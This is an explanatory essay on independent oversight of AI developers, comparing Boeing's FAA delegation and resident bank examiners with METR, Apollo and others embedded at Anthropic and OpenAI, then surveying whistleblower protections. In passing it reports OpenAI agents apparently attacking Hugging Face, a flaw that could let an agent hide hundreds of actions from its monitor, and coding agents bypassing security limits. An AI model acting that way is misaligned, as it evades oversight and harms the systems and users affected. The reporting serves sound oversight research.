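The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward. The engines made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far as before. MCAS used only one of the MAX's two angle sensors at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

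The transportation committee of the House of Representatives published its final report on the MAX in September 2020. Investigators had found several early warnings in Boeing's records:

- In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds.
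- In 2013 employees proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because a new function might require more certification work and more pilot training. A member of the unit that acted for the FAA agreed.
- In December 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS.
- In 2017 Boeing discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the fault in 2020 and told the FAA only after the first crash.

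Several members of the unit knew about the ten-second result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. They may have seen no need to, because Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem as a familiar emergency with a standard response, and the 2012 test involved an earlier version of MCAS. But these employees were supposed to judge such questions as the FAA would, and they could not do that if they adopted Boeing's assumption without showing the FAA the evidence against it.

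In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. That November he realised that MCAS also worked at low speeds, and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The published manual still left out MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

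Boeing also admitted in that agreement that it had disclosed the wider use of MCAS to other FAA staff, who judged whether the aircraft met the safety standards. Part of the failure therefore lay inside the FAA, where one office had information that another needed.

After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the MCAS software. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA therefore knew how dangerous MCAS was before the second crash, in March 2019, but misjudged how long it could wait for the fix.

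### Undue pressure and the reforms

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived potential "undue pressure", meaning pressure that might influence their decisions, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results during its investigation.

The survey did not show that anyone had approved an unsafe part because of such pressure, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond. The 29% figure is more useful, because it means the FAA would have learned very little from a low number of complaints.

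Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA approves each new member of a company's unit and assigns advisers whom members can contact directly. Congress also made it illegal for managers to interfere with a member's work for the FAA, for instance by threatening or harassing the member or assigning conflicting duties. These changes restored some of the direct contact between officials and individual engineers that the FAA had given up in 2009.

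The Act also created an expert panel to study safety culture at Boeing and similar companies. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, interviewed over 250 people and reported in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing encouraged staff to use an internal reporting system called Speak Up, but some doubted that it would keep them anonymous, and many were unsure which of several systems to use. Managers sometimes investigated reports from their own departments.

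Boeing had meanwhile reorganised its unit so that members no longer answered to the managers whose products they checked. The panel thought this had made interference less likely. But it also thought that, more than three years after the reform, managers could still retaliate against employees who met their legal duty to be frank with the FAA, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing used to decide whom to lay off.

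None of the American or European rules on AI gives evaluators a similar role. If one did, the evaluator at the invented company who got the 3-in-10 result could take it to a named official the same day, without waiting for anyone to decide whether it counted as an incident. But the evaluator would need stronger pay protection than Boeing's employees had.

### METR's researchers at Anthropic

The non-profit METR had little freedom in its early work with AI companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described its tests as informal pilots or research collaborations covered by confidentiality agreements.

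Anthropic announced much broader terms on 15 October 2026. CNA reported that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The researchers may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Otherwise, employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

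Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. Each redaction leaves a visible gap, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, provided that it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

If Anthropic ran a study of a dangerous model under attorney–client privilege, as Meta's lawyers allegedly suggested for sensitive research, the exclusion of privileged information might keep METR from ever seeing the results, and METR would have no redaction to object to.

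Anthropic has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
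- The top tier adds access like an employee's, with similar rights to publish. Only METR has it.

The day before the announcement, METR had proposed its own terms for work inside AI companies. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms clearly meet the request for openness about redactions. They also let staff talk to METR, but this permission is less useful if managers can find out who talked.

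The negotiations had been difficult. Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since METR records two security incidents in 2026 in its list of publications. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

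### The evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a more restricted version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The exercise began the day after OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their OpenAI computers stayed in the building.

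They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitoring system. They also found a way OpenAI's programming agents might bypass security limits and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose on their own authority what kind of information had been removed. The pilot therefore worked well for telling OpenAI's engineers about flaws but rather poorly for telling anyone else. A METR employee had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found new weaknesses, which suggests that outside evaluators help even when a company has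 capable staff.

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November gave them less. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training could have encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if one did.
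- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but had proposed a much broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

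None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is probably the first thing a director or regulator would ask about. Transluce may come closer to checking this in early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect decisions to release a model.

OpenAI said no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It has a point about standards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term, and that in practice evaluators often get little access, information or time. But Altman had described the access himself, and OpenAI knew its terms fell well short of what he described.

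### METR's report of 5 November

The most revealing report of this kind is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. If the speedup is large enough, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

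According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, and internal surveys and analyses, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The scope of the interviews, agreed in advance, was broad but excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

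METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research.

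Staff thought the effect on their own work was far larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. METR treated these informal polls on the company's Slack as very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and one person's speed is different from a whole company's. Its caution about the figure suggests that it wasn't only trying to alarm readers.

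The conclusion was unwelcome to Anthropic because Dario Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down, and because the company was about to offer its shares to the public. METR had also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Only an evaluator with access to the private material could have made that comparison. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, added that Anthropic already seemed to her to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

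METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. As a result, METR wrote, "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". The terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose how much access it had received, whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

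Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied the same day. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to reach them. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but thought revealing exactly what was causing the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about.

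That argument is stronger than most reasons for secrecy, because a description of what speeds up AI research would help people speed it up. But Anthropic would have strong commercial reasons to make the argument even if it were weak, and readers of the public version cannot tell whether the withheld passages were hazardous or only commercially valuable. The loss is greater because the evidence was ambiguous. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it, so other experts might have read it differently.

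McCandlish described this project as separate from the embedded team announced in October, whose terms limit redactions to narrow categories. The November report therefore shows what happened under the older, looser rules. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the new categories as customer data, privileged information and model architecture, all of which CNA describes as off limits to METR altogether. If that list is complete, Anthropic would have had to leave in much of what it removed, such as figures on computing power, under the new terms. Outsiders will be able to judge those terms better when METR publishes something that Anthropic would have liked to cut.

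### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's researchers to resident examiners, the officials whom supervisors station inside the largest banks. Both work on site and see problems while there is still time to act, but an examiner's legal position is very different.

American bank examiners work for a public authority, which decides whom to send to a bank and when they leave. They have a legal right to see the bank's records and can question its officers under oath. Obstructing them is a crime. A bank can give them privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else, so its lawyers have less reason to hold those documents back. After leaving the authority, a senior examiner must wait a year before taking a paid job at the same bank. The authority can also order a bank to change its practices.

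| Who does the checking | Who chooses them | What they can see | Who reads the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Boeing, with the FAA's approval | What their work at Boeing involves | Boeing and the FAA |
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Anthropic | Roughly what risk staff see, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Anthropic and METR |
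| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | OpenAI | Code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI and the evaluators |
| Resident bank examiners | The supervisor | The bank's records, including privileged ones | The supervisor and usually the bank |

METR has one advantage over a bank examiner, because it can tell the public what it found. Examiners' reports are confidential, and bank customers may learn of a problem only after the bank has failed. But an examiner's full report goes to an authority with the power to act on it, whereas METR gives everyone else a redacted version and sends the full report only to Anthropic, which already had the evidence.

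Letting an authority read the whole text would largely remove this difficulty, since officials are not competitors and can keep secrets. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the material. Routinely sending full reports to a government institute would be less dramatic and would not depend on politicians' interest in a particular case.

Resident examiners have also failed to catch problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades made in its London office, although its supervisor, the OCC, had about 65 examiners on site. Senate investigators found that the bank had omitted important data about the trades from its reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had missed warnings in the reports it did receive.

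Examiners can also grow too close to a bank. Carmen Segarra examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which dismissed her in 2012. She said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. In 2014, journalists published recordings she had secretly made of some meetings, which suggested that some of her colleagues were very reluctant to challenge the bank. A review that the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 had warned of the same reluctance.

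### When the company picks its evaluator

A company that chooses its evaluators can choose lenient ones, as the factories in Gujarat could. It can also decline to invite a strict one back.

METR's record offers some reassurance. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of its criticisms was that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on was too small and too coarse to be much evidence of the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. The harsh review evidently did not make Anthropic shut METR out, at least at a time when Anthropic wanted to show that it welcomed scrutiny.

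Anthropic has little financial leverage over METR. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it cannot do these assessments without access that only the companies can give. An evaluator may soften its findings to keep that access, just as it might to keep a fee.

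Other evaluators are more exposed to pressure from the companies they evaluate. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and it has a reason to be agreeable because Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom after the present review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic and may hope for further contracts. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before inviting it in as an evaluator, and Goodfire reportedly refused.

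An authority could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each company, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. Companies would object that few organisations have the skills and that assigned evaluators would be strangers with access to company secrets. The authority could partly address the concern about secrets by letting a company reject an evaluator for a stated security reason, and by publishing how often each company did so.

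### Six readers in a large company

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag in October. He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while trying to design its own tests, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades.

How much this matters depends on how many documents mention a finding. Suppose the evaluators can read a random 5% of a company's relevant documents (an invented figure). They have a 5% chance of seeing a dangerous result that appears in only one document, about a 40% chance if it appears in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and about a 92% chance if it appears in 50. A small team will therefore probably notice a problem that half the company is discussing but miss one that a single manager has kept quiet.

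METR's team can search, ask for particular test logs and concentrate on the few questions that matter most, as it did in the November report. That report took 11 weeks, but the invented company had nine days. A team that spread its time over every model and every danger would find fewer problems than one that picked a few. But if the company helped choose those few, it would know which areas the team had not examined.

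Adding people would help, but the case of the 65 examiners at JPMorgan suggests that numbers alone are not enough. The most efficient way to find one bad result among thousands of documents is to have someone who knows about it point it out.

### Whether staff will talk to evaluators

OpenAI's terms make such a conversation difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. None of the four groups can see the internal Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told WXPR that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

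Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, and it pushes evaluators to check what they hear, as they should anyway. OpenAI adds that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, but an evaluator who asks shows the company whom to suspect.

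Fear can do a lot of damage without silencing everyone. Suppose 20 employees know about a bad result and each has a 10% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to about 18%. In reality people don't decide independently, because they all watch what happens to the first colleague who speaks.

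OpenAI staff had recently seen the company dismiss three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, all three thought the November terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Anthropic's rules are much more open, since they tell staff to treat METR's researchers almost as colleagues. But METR has no say over pay or jobs at Anthropic, and could do little for an employee whose manager objected to what they had told METR.

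## Protection for staff who report

An employee who knows about a suppressed finding can take it to a director, an official or an outside evaluator, but the employer may retaliate. In most American states an employer can dismiss someone at any time and for almost any reason, so the employee is protected only if a law or contract forbids dismissal for reporting.

### Reports, leaks, resignations and disagreements

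Protected reporting means telling someone about a danger or wrongdoing in circumstances where the law forbids retaliation. Protection depends more on those circumstances than on the importance of the information. Suppose an evaluator at the invented company learns that managers have left the 3-in-10 result out of the board's papers. The law may forbid the company to punish the evaluator for reporting this to California's attorney general. Sending the same information to a journalist is a leak, and the company can usually dismiss the evaluator for breaking a confidentiality agreement, even if the information is accurate and the public benefits from reading it.

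People who resign in protest, as Jan Leike and David Robinson did, no longer have a job to lose, but they may still hold shares in the company and must keep its technical information secret. The company also loses someone who might have reported the next bad result.

In an ordinary disagreement, people draw different conclusions from the same facts. If a manager has read the full result and still wants to launch, an evaluator who wanted a delay has only been overruled. But the line between a disagreement and a protected report isn't sharp, because most whistleblower laws require no special form or wording. A remark to a manager can qualify if the law covers its subject.

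Evaluation teams are employed to tell managers about dangers. An employer could therefore argue that a report is unprotected because making it was part of the evaluator's job, or because managers already knew what it said. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking even when reporting is part of the employee's job, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that this protection applies even if the recipient already knew. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, does not repeat the wording about job duties in its section on catastrophic risks, so a court may have to decide whether the same rule applies there.

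### What a claimant must show

Someone who sues over retaliation usually has to establish five things:

1. The person belongs to a group that the law covers. Contractors and former employees often do not.
2. The report concerned a subject that the law lists, such as a crime or a danger to public safety.
3. It went to a recipient that the law recognises, such as a manager or a regulator.
4. The person had reasonable grounds for believing the report, even if it later turned out to be wrong.
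5. The report helped to cause the punishment.

The claim fails if any of these five conditions is not met. If an evaluator thinks each has an 80% chance of being met, and the five are independent, the chance that all are met is about 33% (0.8⁵). The evaluator has to make this estimate before reporting, often without a lawyer.

A retaliatory motive is usually the hardest part of a claim to prove, because employers rarely write it down. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing alone does not show an outsider whether her objections led to the dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First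 Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

### SB 53's protection for AI staff

*California SB 53* (2025) gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Internal evaluators should usually qualify. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken its duties under SB 53, such as the duty to follow its own safety framework.

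Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts, including violations of SB 53. A software engineer outside the safety team could therefore report that the company had hidden an incident, but would have no clear protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that broke no law.

It is unclear which staff count as "covered employees" under SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research institute LawAI, explains that the term might include only a few members of the safety team or might extend to everyone who works on information security. The law generally doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to attack safeguards or run tests. It also doesn't protect outside evaluation groups or their staff.

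The law also limits who may receive a report. A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. An employee who warns the public directly has no explicit protection, even if the danger is imminent.

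Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. Few other laws require an AI company to show directors its employees' warnings.

An employee can use this channel if they believe in good faith that their report is true, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Suppose an evaluator sincerely suspects, from one ambiguous log entry, that a model has deceived its monitors. The evaluator may report the suspicion anonymously. If the company then identifies and punishes the evaluator, a court could decide that the log entry did not give reasonable cause, and the evaluator would have no claim under this part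 of SB 53.

A company may easily work out who sent a report. If only six people knew about the 3-in-10 result, details in the report, such as the time of a test, may narrow the candidates to one or two. LawAI points out that the law does not explicitly forbid a company from looking for the sender.

SB 53's rules of proof are more favourable to employees. An employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Suppose a judge accepts that the report contributed but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway for such reasons. The company's defence would succeed under the usual civil standard, which requires only that a fact be more likely than not, but it would probably fail under SB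 53, because clear and convincing evidence has to make a fact highly probable.

A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider how the employer's punishment of one employee might frighten others. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees. California's labour commissioner can impose a fine of only $10,000. LawAI considers this far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million, though damages in a lawsuit could be much larger.

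### Would SB 53 protect the evaluator with the 3-in-10 result?

The evaluator at the invented company is almost certainly a covered employee, and the attorney general is a permitted recipient, but it is less clear what the evaluator could report. Before the launch, the company has not broken its promise to add safeguards, so there may be no violation to report. The evaluator could instead report a catastrophic risk, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the model could do harm above SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

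A model that can break into a well-defended network might do that much harm, but three successes on a practice network aren't enough to tell. SB 53 also defines the relevant cyber-attack as one without meaningful human oversight. LawAI reads this as excluding attacks that a person directs, however large. The evaluator would have a much stronger claim after the launch, when the company had clearly broken its own framework and customers already had the model.

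Even a protected report might not stop the launch, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports received from covered employees. This should at least show whether anyone is using these protections.

### European whistleblower law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. From August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

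The directive covers more people than SB 53 does. It protects contractors, former employees, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. Protecting relatives matters because, according to LawAI, both members of a couple in the San Francisco area often work for AI companies.

European rules are also more useful before a launch, because people may report breaches that are very likely to happen as well as past ones. An evaluator in Paris who learned that managers planned to leave the 3-in-10 result out of the model report for the AI Office could report the plan before they sent it. The evaluator could go to the authorities without first using the company's own channel. In some cases the evaluator could also go public, for instance if the authorities had failed to act in time or if there were reasonable grounds to think the public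 was in imminent danger.

Once employees show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action. In California, employees also have to prove some link between the report and the harm before the burden shifts to the employer.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects only reports about breaches of law, and a dangerous ability in a model is not itself a breach. Each member state has written the directive into its own law, with different penalties and procedures. An evaluator in San Francisco with a Californian contract can report to the EU's AI Office, but probably could not rely on European employment law if dismissed.

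### The proposed federal law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees, only separate laws for fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to add one for AI. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It has no threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, so the evaluator with the 3-in-10 result would have a much better chance of qualifying for protection before the launch.

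The bill covers current employees, former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would also prevent companies from using agreements signed before a dispute to force retaliation claims into private arbitration. Arbitration usually keeps the evidence confidential, so directors, investors and other employees may never learn what happened.

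The bill has support from both parties but has moved slowly. It is with the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Twenty-two organisations sent that committee's chairman a letter of support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Legal 500 still described it as pending on 5 November. Congress had not settled the defence bill by mid-November either. Senator Tim Kaine expected at the time that negotiators would finish it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

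Congress could also weaken the protections evaluators already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes a sponsor's office as saying that a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The FRONTIER Act came from a wider draft that included protections for whistleblowers. If Congress replaced the state laws but dropped those protections, evaluators in California could lose the right to report catastrophic risks when no law has been broken.

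### What a stock listing adds

Employees of listed companies have had federal protection since 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee who is punished for reporting first complains to the Labor Department, normally within 180 days, and can go to court if the department takes too long. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, but not that the employer meant to retaliate.

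The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards. If the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties because of someone's information, it pays that person between 10% and 30% of the money. The act also lets employees claim double back pay for retaliation, but the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who reported only internally would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley.

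Anthropic's staff gained the Sarbanes-Oxley protections when the company listed its shares in 2026. These protections would cover an evaluator who reported that the company had misled investors about a model's test results, but not one who reported a danger the company had said nothing about.

| Law | People it protects | What they may report | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | In force |
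| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law | In force |
| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Actual or very likely breaches of the Act | In force since August 2026 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud on shareholders and violations of SEC rules | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers and violations of law | Before Congress |

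### OpenAI's exit agreements and company policies

A company can discourage former employees from speaking without dismissing anyone. OpenAI, for example, required departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Vox published the terms in May 2024.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described the GPT-4 test in India, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million of shares at stake. After the press coverage, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would, and it released most former employees from their promises. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, but Vox then published company documents that included the provision and had his signature.

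In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism of risks and to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

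OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year. In it, the company promises not to retaliate against employees who report in good faith and offers several ways to report, including an anonymous hotline. Anthropic had also used some agreements that forbade criticism. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would not use such clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Under xAI's framework, staff may report imminent threats to public safety to the government.

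These policies can protect more than the law does. Anthropic's promise covers public criticism, which SB 53 does not protect. But the company interprets its own policy, and an employee who thinks it has done so unfairly may be unable to challenge it in court. The policies also leave confidentiality agreements in place, and those cover much of what an evaluator would need to reveal to be believed.

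### What happened to people who reported fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17% of the cases to light, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In 82% of the cases where the researchers could identify the employee, that person had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had been given significantly different duties.

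That figure is based on few people, since 17% of 216 is about 37 and some of those remained anonymous. It also overstates the danger of reporting in general, because if a manager listens to an early warning and fixes the problem, there is no public fraud to study. Many of the cases also predate the Sarbanes-Oxley protections. The study shows what often happened to people whose company did not want to listen, who are the people most in need of protection.

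Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large. SB 53 offers no such reward.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reporting in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using records from NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies. Their 2018 summary of the research described more than 1.2 million reports by employees of listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer legal problems later. An increase of one standard deviation in use of the system was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements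 over three years.

The study suggests that more complaints can be a sign that employees trust the system and managers act on what they hear, rather than a sign of more wrongdoing. It cannot prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, because well-run companies may both encourage complaints and avoid trouble in other ways. Hotline reports also mostly concern matters such as harassment and conflicts between colleagues, which are far more common than evidence of a dangerous AI model. Still, directors who receive an empty summary from SB 53's anonymous channel every quarter would have reason to ask whether employees know about the channel and trust it.

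### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It is based partly on interviews and statements from the researchers, while OpenAI has disclosed little of its evidence.

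All three cared about keeping AI models' reasoning readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read these steps to look for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that called on companies to preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

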